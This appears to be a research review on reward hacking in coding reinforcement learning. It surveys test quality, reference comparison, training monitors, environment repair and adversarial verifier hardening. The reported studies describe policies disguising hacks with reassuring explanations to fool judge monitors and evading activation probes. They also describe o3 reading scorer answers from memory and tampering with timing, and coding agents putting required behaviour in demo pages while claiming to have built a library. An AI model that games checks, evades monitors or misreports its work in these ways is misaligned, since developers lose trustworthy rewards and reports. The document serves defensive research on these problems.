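Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different versions of the SWE-Gym tasks. Each version had 512 tasks, and each result is the average of three runs. The table shows the share of tasks solved per attempt on two benchmarks that share no codebases with the training tasks. The first benchmark is a 397-task portion of SWE-bench Verified.

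| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The original and audited sets were equally difficult for the starting model, so the gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points don't come from easier tasks. The common shortcut of dropping tasks that the model never solves did not produce the same gains. Unfair tests do harm mainly when they reject some correct patches and accept others, because GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every rollout fails.

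The extra tests were meant to reject wrong patches. They made no detectable difference, but they covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores could miss an improvement in correctness.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, measured the effect of stronger tests more directly. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks, and on 5,351 of these a wrong patch earned the full reward. They strengthened most of the weak test suites, requiring that the official fix still pass and that each new check follow from the issue or from established public behaviour. Then they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. With the new tests it reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified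 after 200 steps. With the old tests it never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps, although it seemed to master more of its training tasks. This is good evidence that a fixed list of tests can be improved a great deal without a live reference. But most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run, and the tasks all had tests already known to be weak.

On programming puzzles the gains are smaller. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) kept the number of tests at about 40 per problem and improved their quality. Generating tests from faulty programs and selecting a more diverse set each added about 1.5% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites an experiment on MBPP in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. If leaky tests do so little harm on such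 tasks, replacing them with a live reference can't help much.

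## The case for repairing verifiers and monitoring behaviour during training

A developer chooses a hidden reference or a longer list of tests before training starts, when the policy is at its weakest. By the end of the run, the policy may find gaps in the verifier that neither the developer nor the starting model could have found. On a third view, developers should therefore put more of their effort into watching how the policy earns its rewards during the run and closing gaps as they appear.

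### Why a fixed verifier may not last

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that every verifier is a stand-in for what the user wants, which nobody can write down completely. People often can't say what they expected until they see a program that gets it wrong. Training widens the gap between the verifier and the user's wishes, because the policy can earn reward by exploiting those differences as well as by doing the task. The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves, so the verifier has to improve too.

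The argument uses three criteria. A reward is scalable if a developer can produce it cheaply for enough tasks, faithful if it reflects most of what the user wants, and robust if it holds up on unusual inputs and when a policy trains on it. According to the Qwen Team, most verifiers meet only two of these. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wants. Language model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

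Reference comparison could meet all three criteria for a task like the Fibonacci function, where the reference defines the right output for every input. It would be less faithful for a repair with many acceptable outputs.

The Qwen Team's general claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves correctly. That rules out a perfect verifier for arbitrary programs, but it doesn't show that a policy will find the flaws in a good verifier. Zhang's small models showed no sign of learning to exploit even a leaky test suite. The stronger evidence for the team's view comes from agents that work in a whole codebase and have many more ways to get the reward.

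### Monitoring what the policy does

The Qwen Team surveyed seven kinds of shortcut in its policy's rollouts and built a monitor to catch hacks that no check of outputs can reveal, such as copying an official fix. The monitor compares each rollout's commands, network accesses, opened and edited files, and final patch with a list of suspicious patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the leak it suggests and the response. A match triggers a penalty on individual tokens, the pieces of text that the model generates.

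At regular intervals during training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of recent rollouts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. If a new shortcut keeps recurring, the agent adds it to the list.

The Qwen Team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. On average, the share of attempts that passed the tests but set off the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share that passed without setting it off rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the unmonitored model would rank higher on a leaderboard that counted only passes.

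The same monitor shaped the training and decided which solutions were clean. If the policy learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, solutions that used it would count as clean, and the true gain could be smaller than 20 points.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied how policies learn to evade monitors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles in an environment with a known flaw, and repeated each experiment ten times. They tried two kinds of monitor: a language model that judged the answers, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). With a simple penalty for flagged answers, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

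Policies trained against the judge learned to surround their hacks with reassuring text. They put explanations after the code in 29% of hacks, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. The accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The text also misled three judges that the policies had never trained against, whose accuracy fell by 30% to 34%.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. A real monitor repeats its mistakes, so the policy can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors. Fresh random inputs help a reference comparison for a similar reason.

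Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also strengthened the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. In one heavy-penalty setting, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged rollouts from training stopped the policy from shifting its activations to avoid detection by the probe, although some runs still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. Without a monitor, all runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on easy ones, which fits the way GRPO computes advantages. None of the methods eliminated hacking without some loss of performance, and Wong and colleagues warn that monitoring "is not a substitute for careful environment design".

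### Repairing the environment and leaving the reward alone

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares lowering a suspicious rollout's reward, removing the rollout or its task from the training data, and repairing the environment that rewarded it. The paper's method, developed at Tencent, repairs the environment. The suspicious rollout keeps its reward, and the repaired environment replaces the old one in later training steps.

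The policy then has little incentive to disguise what it is doing, because neither the reward nor the detectors depend on its explanations. The detectors check only what the code does, such as whether it edits protected files, reads data it shouldn't need, interferes with scoring, or gives different results in a clean copy of the environment. If they also checked the policy's reasoning, an honest account of a shortcut would get the shortcut closed sooner, which would give the policy an incentive to hide it.

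When a detector flags a rollout that passed, a 32-billion-parameter model inspects the evidence and proposes a repair. It might move the scoring to a separate process, make the tests read-only, compare outputs as plain data or add new tests. The system adopts the repair only if it passes three gates:

1. The task statement, the function signatures and the existing scored checks remain intact.
2. Every rollout that exposed the flaw fails when the system runs it again.
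3. The reference solution, if there is one, still passes, and so do earlier rollouts that passed without raising an alarm.

The repair model gets three tries, after which the environment stays as it was.

Together, the second and third gates protect against false alarms. When a detector flags a correct program, the second gate accepts a repair only if that program then fails the tests, and the third only if the reference still passes. No repair can meet both conditions if the two programs behave alike under the tests. False alarms caused 448 repair jobs, and the gates rejected every proposed repair. But correct programs can behave differently. In the pandas task, a new test that required the official warning could have rejected a correct alternative while the official fix still passed.

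Lu and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter policy over 160 training steps. The 256 training repositories had eight kinds of weakness, such as tests that the policy could edit or stored answers that it could read. After repairing one repository, the system could copy the repair to similar ones if the result passed the first and third gates. It secured all 256 with 11 direct repairs and 341 copies.

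The table shows the average share of rollouts with reward hacking during training and the share of 120 held-out tasks that the trained policy solved honestly at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8). The starting model's Pass@8 was 24.2%.

| Response to a flagged rollout | Hacking during training | Held-out Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, from a judge that reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
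| Penalty, from a judge that reads only code | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, from the execution detectors | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Ignore the rollout | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair it and copy the repair | 0.06% | 46.7% |

In the held-out environments, which still had their flaws, 83.0% of attempts by the policy trained without any response were hacks, compared with none by the policy in the bottom row. Training in repaired environments had changed what the policy tried to do, even where a shortcut would still have worked.

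### Why penalties and filters did worse

The judge that read the policy's reasoning failed because the policy learned to describe its shortcuts as routine engineering. After step 67, the judge caught fewer than 1% of hacks. Removing the reasoning and comments prevented this, but the judge then misread legitimate code, flagging 5.6% of valid solutions and penalising about 86 of them for every real hack it caught.

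The execution detectors failed in a different way. One of them reran each program in a clean environment with an eight-second limit, while the ordinary scoring allowed 30 seconds for the full tests. A correct but slow program could pass the tests, time out in the replay and lose its reward. The penalty affected more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. With the repair method, the same false alarm only triggered an unnecessary repair job, since the program kept its reward.

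Removing flagged tasks failed because each visit to a task gave the detectors many chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly flag a correct rollout with probability α, and a group contains k correct rollouts, the chance of losing the task is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 16 correct rollouts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56% per visit to a task. By step 55, the system had removed 251 of the 256 tasks. Ignoring only the flagged rollouts kept the tasks but left 18.2% of the groups with no differences in reward to learn from. That method scored 40.0%, the same as a run in which a trusted verifier audited a limited number of rollouts.

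The Qwen Team's monitor also used penalties, apparently with more success. It checked commands and file accesses, which are harder to disguise than explanations, and the team kept updating it. But the team didn't compare the monitor with repairing the environments, and the results depend on the monitor's own verdicts.

These comparisons support acting on hacks much more clearly than any one method of doing so. The policy trained with the best repair method solved 56 of the 120 held-out tasks, compared with 48 for ignoring flagged rollouts and 46 for penalties from the same detectors, but Lu and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed. The policy was small and worked on Python tasks in a single turn, without the long series of commands that an agent uses. It had already been trained on 3,000 examples of hacking, so the shortcuts were familiar to it. The eight kinds of weakness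 also closely match what the detectors look for, although the detectors caught two kinds that the policy had never encountered in training.

The experiment also bears on whether repairs have to happen during training. The table gives Pass@8 for four versions of the method.

| When the repairs happen | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| During training | 44.2% | 46.7% |

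Without copying repairs between environments, it mattered a lot whether repairs were made before or during training, because the repair model could fix only nine environments before training. Copying extended a few early repairs to 192 environments, and hacking then stayed at 0.05% throughout training. Repairing during training added five points, but the confidence intervals overlap. These results only weakly support the claim that no verifier repaired before training can withstand hacking, at least over 160 steps with a small policy.

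Delaying repairs by 20 steps made little difference, but delaying them by 50 lowered Pass@8 to 39.2%. In another run, Lu and colleagues began repairs with a policy that was already hacking heavily. Hacking in the training environments fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but 85.7% of the policy's attempts on the unrepaired held-out tasks were still hacks.

### Attacking the verifier before the policy does

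A developer can also look for gaps in a verifier before training by having one model attack it and another repair it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first tested 1,968 tasks and found that leading models could pass 323 of them without solving the task. They then set up a loop in which an attacker, which can read the verifier's code, tries to earn the reward without solving the task. A fixer closes the gap, and a solver attempts the task as intended to check that the repaired verifier still accepts real solutions. The attacker then tries again. Fixers working on different tasks share any repairs that apply to common scoring code.

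On KernelBench, the loop produced defences much like those in the full comparison protocol, including separate processes for the reference and the candidate, protected timing and unpredictable seeds. The success rate of published attack strategies fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, the success rate of a stronger model's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%. But the repaired verifiers accepted 65.2% of honest attempts, down from 76.1%. For one task, the fixer added a check against a reference calculation, which rejected legitimate solutions that used a somewhat different method.

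The only honest solution in the KernelBench loop was the reference, which never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels. It therefore kept passing when the fixers blocked that function, and the final verifier rejected every honest kernel in the evaluation. Zhong and colleagues then had to relax two of the defences, which returned acceptance to normal levels without allowing the attacks to succeed again.

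Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) check repairs more thoroughly in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Their system first moves scoring to a separate container and copies over only the files needed for scoring. Each repair must then pass a review of the change, accept a collection of known honest solutions, and let a new solver complete the task without hints.

On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, isolating the scoring reduced the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9% to 30.1%. Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair reduced it further to 12.1%, even though a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did both the attacking and the repairing. Honest attempts passed almost as often as before, but their success rate would have fallen to 71.2% without the checks on repairs.

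However, Opus 5 still succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts when it could read the verifier's code, although this rate was falling when the 15 rounds ended. A single repair based on a batch of collected attacks, with the same checks, left the rate at 83.3%. A policy in training normally can't read the verifier, but it receives rewards over many steps, which a one-time attacker doesn't. Its chance of finding a gap may therefore lie between the success rates with and without access to the code. Zeng and colleagues leave the use of their loop during reinforcement learning to future work.

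Careful human repair can still leave gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports attacks on a new version of SWE-bench Pro, which its maintainers released after 404 hours of engineering work on the tasks. A model found incorrect patches that passed for 23 of the 100 tasks sampled.

### What repairs need from a reference

Supporters of a hidden reference can reply that repair also needs a trusted standard, because a model that adds a test has to know the right answer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the official fix. In one run, a language model acting as judge reported that seven of eight faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the new tests on the official fix and the wrong patches confirmed only one. Repair is much more reliable when new tests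 are checked against a reference. For 290 of a later set of 324 wrong patches, the same project produced tests that rejected the wrong patch and accepted the official fix.

The Tencent system relies on references in a similar way. Its third gate checks repairs against the reference solution. When it needs new tests, its repair model generates boundary inputs, and the system runs the reference on them to get the expected outputs. This method sharply reduced hacking in a separate experiment on tasks with very few tests. It is a form of reference comparison in which inputs are chosen when a problem appears, instead of being newly drawn for every group.

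Lu and colleagues also tried a version that used earlier clean rollouts as the standard instead of reference solutions. It reached a Pass@8 of 45.8%, almost the same as the full method. But most of the weaknesses in that experiment were in the scoring setup, and a developer can lock a file or isolate a process without knowing the right output for a new input. If a clean-looking rollout was wrong, the third gate would also protect its mistake.

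The reply supports keeping a correct program available for repairs, but it doesn't show that every reward should come from a live comparison. A live comparison also sometimes needs repair, as KernelBench's input generator did. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long coding tasks, combines the two approaches. For optimisation tasks, its verifiers generate inputs during scoring and use different inputs to check correctness and speed. They run the agent's code under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs. The developers also attacked the verifiers while building them.

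## What random comparison catches that fixed tests miss

A harness that draws new inputs for every group has a new chance each time to catch a mistake that a fixed list of inputs would always miss. The chance depends on how many of the possible inputs expose the mistake.

### The chance of catching a wrong program

Suppose the generator draws its inputs independently, and each draw has probability p of exposing a mistake in the candidate. One draw misses the mistake with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching the program is therefore

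$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When p is small, the harness needs about 3/p draws to catch the program 95% of the time.

The lookup program in the Fibonacci example is wrong on all but four of its 10,001 possible inputs, so its p is 0.9996. But a program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes 100 draws about 90% of the time, and the harness needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of catching it.

The value of p depends on the generator as well as the program. For the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, p was 0, because KernelBench's generator never drew a negative number.

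Because a policy usually returns to the same task several times during training, small chances of detection add up. If a wrong program fails on a random draw with probability p = 0.004 and the harness makes 100 draws per visit, a policy that writes this program on 12 visits has a 99% chance of being caught at least once. But the program still earns the reward on about two visits in three, and on those visits training doesn't distinguish it from a correct program. Repeated visits therefore reduce the benefit of being wrong on rare inputs without eliminating it.

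### A mistake that few inputs expose

Lu and colleagues give an example from their training runs. The task is to take a whole number a and find

$$\max_{1 \le b < a} \gcd(a \text{ XOR } b,\; a \text{ AND } b)$$

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both arguments. XOR and AND work on binary digits: XOR gives a 1 wherever the digits of a and b differ, and AND gives a 1 wherever both digits are 1. (The paper prints ⊗ for the second operation and doesn't define it. AND fits the paper's numbers, and OR would give the same answers, because a OR b is the sum of the other two quantities.)

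For most values of a, the best b has the opposite binary digits. If a is 10 (1010 in binary), then b is 5 (0101). Their XOR is 15 and their AND is 0, and the greatest common divisor of 15 and 0 is 15.

Flipping every binary digit of a to get b fails when all the digits are 1, that is, when a = 2^k − 1, because b would be 0 and it must be at least 1. For these values, a XOR b equals a − b and a AND b equals b, so the problem becomes finding the largest divisor of a that is smaller than a. The answer is 1 for the prime numbers 3 and 7, but 5 for 15.

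The visible tests used only 3 and 7. The policy's program returned 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, which fits both tests and fails at 15. If it is correct everywhere else, the only numbers up to 1,000 that expose it are 15, 63, 255 and 511. A uniform draw from 1 to 1,000 therefore exposes it with probability p = 0.004. A hundred draws catch it 33% of the time, and about 750 catch it 95% of the time. With only 1,000 possible inputs, testing all of them would be simpler.

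A program in *Countdown-Code* had almost the same visible tests but a much more obvious mistake. The task was to find the largest divisor of n smaller than n. The tests were again 3 and 7, both with the answer 1, and a trained model wrote a function that always returned 1. That is wrong for 831 of the 999 numbers from 2 to 1,000, so three random draws would catch it more than 99% of the time. Both programs fit the same two samples, but this one is about 200 times as likely as the earlier one to fail on a random input.

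### Better input generators

A *boundary-biased* generator draws some of its inputs from cases where programs often fail, such as empty lists, repeated items, the largest permitted number, or values on either side of a threshold. For a task about binary digits, powers of two are an obvious choice. Suppose the generator draws half its inputs uniformly from the range and the other half from a list of every power of two in the range and their immediate neighbours. The table compares this generator with a uniform one on the gcd program.

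| Range of a | Inputs that expose the mistake | Uniform draws for a 95% chance | Boundary-biased draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 4 | about 750 | 36 |
| Up to 1,000,000 | 11 | about 272,000 | 29 |

Widening the range makes uniform draws nearly useless, because the range grows much faster than the number of inputs that expose the mistake. The boundary-biased generator isn't affected, since about a fifth of the numbers on its list expose the mistake. The choice of input generator therefore matters far more than randomness. A fixed test at a = 15 would also catch this program every time, but the policy could learn to fit a fixed list of tests.

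Boundary bias can miss bugs because the developer has to guess where the boundaries are. Favouring powers of two, for example, would not help catch a function that mishandles 31 December. This is one reason to draw some inputs uniformly.

*Coverage-guided* generation finds some boundaries automatically. A program called a fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and makes small changes to them to create more inputs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, explain that plain random inputs tend to follow common paths through a program and miss mistakes in deeply nested branches.

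Coverage guidance could help with the gcd program, depending on how the reference works. If the reference searches for a divisor of a, it probably has a branch that runs only when it finds one. An input of 15 reaches that branch and 7 does not, so the fuzzer would have a reason to keep 15. If the reference tries every b instead, 15 and 7 may run the same lines of code, and coverage would give the fuzzer no reason to prefer either.

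*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses a language model to write the generator and a fuzzer to explore the inputs. The model reads the reference and at least one example input, then writes code that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into valid inputs. For a function that looks for a number in a sorted list, the generator builds sorted lists and takes the number sometimes from the list and sometimes from elsewhere, so that some searches succeed and others fail.

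The tool checks that the generator compiles, runs it on 100 random byte strings, and confirms that the reference finishes normally on each resulting input. If a check fails, the tool returns the errors to the model for another try, up to three attempts in total. The fuzzer then compares the two programs on up to 1,000 different inputs, using coverage of both programs to guide its search.

Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. The inputs reached an average of 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones, and only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference fail. The tool caught every wrong program that differed from the reference by a single edit, and 92% of the wrong programs that a person or another model had written independently.

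The benchmarks' fixed test suites, whose medians ranged from 108 to 944 tests per task, determined which programs counted as wrong. In the remaining 8%, these tests therefore caught a mistake that up to 1,000 guided inputs had missed. The experiment couldn't measure how often guided inputs catch mistakes that fixed tests miss, because a wrong program that passed the fixed tests counted as correct. Dristi and Dwyer say that in an earlier study of rewritten code, the same technique found differences that existing tests had missed. They didn't compare coverage guidance with plain random inputs from the same generator, so it isn't clear how much the guidance contributed.

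A fuzzer that adapts its inputs to each candidate complicates reinforcement learning, because the rollouts in a group then face different tests. He et al. choose among several candidates without a reference by fuzzing one program and running the others on the resulting inputs. A training harness could similarly fuzz the reference and give every rollout the same inputs. The fuzzer would then not search for branches that exist only in a candidate, where a shortcut might be.

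### Boundary tests on weakly tested tasks

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of better inputs on 32 tasks whose only weakness was having just two or three tests each. The harness already ran programs in a separate process, compared outputs as plain data, locked the test files and kept stored answers out of the workspace, so more isolation repaired none of the tasks. A language model repaired 30 of them by adding boundary tests, with 154 new checks in total.

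They then trained a policy for 60 steps in each of three setups.

| Setup | Test repairs during training | Reward hacking during training | Held-out tasks solved honestly (Pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 0 | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Boundary tests, triggered by signs of tampering or unusual execution | 1 | 22.2% | 35.0% |
| Boundary tests, also triggered when rollouts disagree | 88 | 2.1% | 35.0% |

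The middle row used the same repair model as the bottom one, but the detectors almost never triggered it, because a program with only a wrong formula shows no signs of tampering. The extra detector in the bottom row generates five new inputs from the task statement and runs the passing programs on them. If two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong, and the system starts a repair.

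This detector doesn't use a reference. The system uses one only after the detector raises an alarm, to supply the expected outputs for the new boundary tests and to check the repair. The policy's programs are then run on the longer list of fixed tests, without live comparison against the reference. Lu and colleagues don't report running their reference-free version on these 32 tasks.

A live comparison would avoid the failure in the middle row, because it doesn't wait for a detector. It could also catch a mistake that every program in the group shares, which a comparison between rollouts can easily miss. But five uniform draws would not be enough for either method. With `a` up to 1,000, they would expose the gcd program only 2% of the time.

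A developer could also have added boundary tests to all the tasks before training. The repair model could fix 30 of the 32 when asked directly, but Lu and colleagues didn't train a policy on tasks repaired in advance. Less hacking also didn't clearly produce a better policy. The bottom two rows have the same Pass@8, although one had ten times as much hacking as the other. Sixty steps on 32 tasks may be too little training for a difference to appear.

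### Model judges as an alternative

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EVILGENIE* that held-out tests did little to improve the detection of reward hacking once a language model was judging the programs. They gave coding agents 154 difficult contest problems, with most of the tests in a file the agents could read and edit. They held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. On clearly stated problems, GPT-5 as judge caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one solution.

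The held-out tests did worse. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were hacks and three were heuristics that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Three other heuristic solutions passed all the visible and held-out tests.

In the study by Gabor and colleagues, the held-out tests came from the same lists as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. This weakness doesn't carry over directly to reference comparison. One heuristic in the study tried every arrangement for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, on the guess that most large tests had the answer 0. Ten more tests from the same list may well fit that guess, but a generator that produces large inputs with nonzero answers would show that it was wrong. Gabor and colleagues suggest that weak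 test suites may explain part of their result.

The four honest attempts also matter less for training than for detection. They are false alarms for someone counting hacks, but training should not reward a program that misses an edge case or exceeds the time limit.

Later studies are less favourable to judges. Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed hacks among the 308 solutions they used to compare judges. Wong and colleagues tested four newer judges on 1,577 coding solutions, with thresholds set to allow about 5% false alarms. The judges caught 67% to 87% of the hacks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. Those cases came from an audit that targeted disagreements, so they don't measure the judges' general accuracy.

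Judges have particular trouble with code that is wrong without looking dishonest. Deshpande and colleagues found that models tended to describe degenerate implementations as poor engineering instead of reward hacking, even when given a more specific prompt. On Dristi and Dwyer's independently written programs, three judges caught between 51% and 82% of the wrong ones, while running the programs on generated inputs caught 92%. The weakest judge also offered inputs to expose the mistakes, but only 11% of them did.

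This later work undermines the idea that a judge can replace a comparison of outputs, although judges remain useful for catching hacks that leave the output correct. It doesn't show that a few held-out tests detect hacks well.

Gabor and colleagues also found a way strict comparison could make matters worse. Nine of their problems had flawed tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers. For one problem, any pair (A, 1) is correct for the input 1, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). The agent Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. A hidden reference and fresh inputs would prevent the hardcoding, but with a strict comparator they would also reject almost every valid solution.

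### A wrong output does not prove intent

A comparison can show that a program is wrong, but not why. *Countdown-Code* includes a program that a trained model wrote for a list problem. The task allows numbers to be rearranged and lowered, but the final list must start with 1, and neighbouring numbers may differ by at most 1. The program sorts the list and lowers each number that is too far above the one before it, but it never sets the first number to 1. It passes all three visible tests because each contains a 1, which sorting puts first.

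If the generator draws numbers from a wide range, few of its lists will contain a 1, and nearly every draw will expose the mistake. Like the lookup program, this program has a high p, but nothing in it refers to the tests. *Countdown-Code* classifies it as an ordinary bug. The function that always returned 1 is different because, according to its comments, it overrides the implementation "to make the test pass".

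To separate the two kinds of failure, *Countdown-Code* has a language model examine each solution together with the visible and hidden tests. The model's agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, relies mainly on evidence in the code, such as a chain of conditions that match the test inputs exactly, and uses the agent's messages only as supporting evidence.

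Training can often proceed without determining whether a failing program is cheating or honestly mistaken, because both kinds are wrong and should lose the reward. But a developer can't tell whether the policy is learning to cheat just by counting failures on hidden inputs, because that count would also rise if the tasks became harder.

### Requirements that outputs do not reveal

A program can match the reference on every input and still not be what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table written in React as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. The agents could read and run the original. The researchers wrote 222 differential tests, each checking that the new table matched the original in one behaviour.

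A library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a demonstration page. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked and see which ones passed, though they couldn't read the test code. In the other six, they had no access to the tests.

Without the tests, the agents built genuine but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never used the tests, and its library scored 161.

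In seven of those 11 high-scoring runs, the agent put some of the required behaviour, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page. The matching part of the library was either missing or unused. One submission scored 221 with a single 1,758-line file and no library, but the agent reported that it had built the requested components.

Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run that scored 222, they replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to another submission with the same score made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

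More random inputs would not have helped, because the demonstration pages behaved like the original. The missing requirement was about where the code should be, which doesn't affect the page's output. Ma and colleagues don't call the behaviour reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all. But if a training environment based its reward on the same score, the policy would earn the reward without delivering the library.

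The agents also neglected other things that the tests didn't measure. Each of the Claude agent's three runs without access to the tests produced a package file for publishing the library and at least ten test files. None of its six runs with access produced either.

The study covers one task and two agents. The agents could run the tests repeatedly while they worked, and one did so 114 times. A hidden comparison would not allow this, but it wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because a policy in training also learns over many attempts what the reward depends on.

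A developer can reduce this problem by calling the part that the user needs. If the task specifies the library's interface, the harness can supply its own demonstration page and ignore the agent's. Ma and colleagues did something similar for the six runs without tests, but they had to write a separate page for each because every library had a different structure. A harness could also disable the library and check that the tests then fail.

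Ordinary functions have the same problem on a smaller scale. DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed text, so it wouldn't detect a function that returns the right number but also deletes a file. The harness would also have to compare the state of the file system after each run to catch that.

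## Keeping the reference and its answers away from the policy

Reference comparison rewards the right behaviour only if the policy has no easier way to match the reference than writing a correct program. The harness has to protect the reference's source code, its outputs on the drawn inputs, and the seed that determines those inputs. Some tasks deliberately give the policy the source code, which makes it more important to protect the outputs and the seed.

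### Three secrets

A policy that can read the reference's source code can copy it, which replaces all of the work if the task is to write a function from a description. The reference's outputs need to stay hidden while the candidate runs, because a candidate that can read them can return them without calculating anything. The input generator's seed needs to stay hidden until the policy submits its program, because a policy that knows the seed can run the generator and write a program that handles only the inputs the harness will use. After submission, the seed reveals little, since the candidate is about to receive the inputs anyway.

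A policy that has both the source code and the seed can compute the outputs itself. When the task shows the source code, protection against stored answers therefore depends on keeping the seed hidden from the policy.

| Task | Source code | Outputs on the drawn inputs | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function written from a description | hide | hide | hide until submission |
| Faster kernel, port or translation | show, as the specification | hide | hide until submission |
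| Repair of a public codebase, scored with fixed tests | hide the official fix | hide the tests' expected values | none |

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most benchmarks for Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels, require the model to translate a PyTorch program. The model has to read this reference program, as in KernelBench, so the harness can only stop the finished kernel from calling it.

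The safest way to hide the reference is to remove it from the machine that runs the candidate. For example, a Rust translation of a Python program can run in a container with no Python interpreter and no copy of the Python program. This is harder for KernelBench tasks, because the candidate is a PyTorch class and needs the library that performs the reference's operations. Cheng and colleagues therefore check which PyTorch operations a kernel calls. If that check missed a plain copy of the reference, the copy would still get a reward of 1 under their formula and lose only the speed bonus.

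Kernel tasks don't have to reveal the reference's source code. Huang and colleagues built 31 tasks from changes merged into AI frameworks such as PyTorch. The model gets a description of the required behaviour, some related code and the interface, but not the merged kernel. A language model wrote the descriptions after the change was known, so they could have given away the solution. Two experienced Triton developers checked each description for details taken from the merged code and rewrote it if it scored badly. Xiaomi takes a similar risk in *MiMo-V2.6*, where a language model writes the task statement from the official fix if no adequate bug report exists. It is instructed to leave out anything that would reveal the solution.

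### Answers in the scorer's memory

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes an early example of a program taking the outputs. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, and the scorer compared the kernel's result with the right answer. The scorer had already calculated that answer and kept it in the same Python process, where code can inspect the variables of the code that called it. The program that o3 wrote found the answer this way and returned it, and it also interfered with the timer.

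Fresh random inputs would not have prevented this, because the scorer would still have calculated the right answer to each one and left it where the program could access it.

A candidate that shares a process with the scorer can also alter the scoring. *Steering RL Training* uses an environment in which setup code defines the tests and the candidate then runs in the same process, so it can overwrite them. The project chose this flaw because it resembles mistakes that researchers could easily make.

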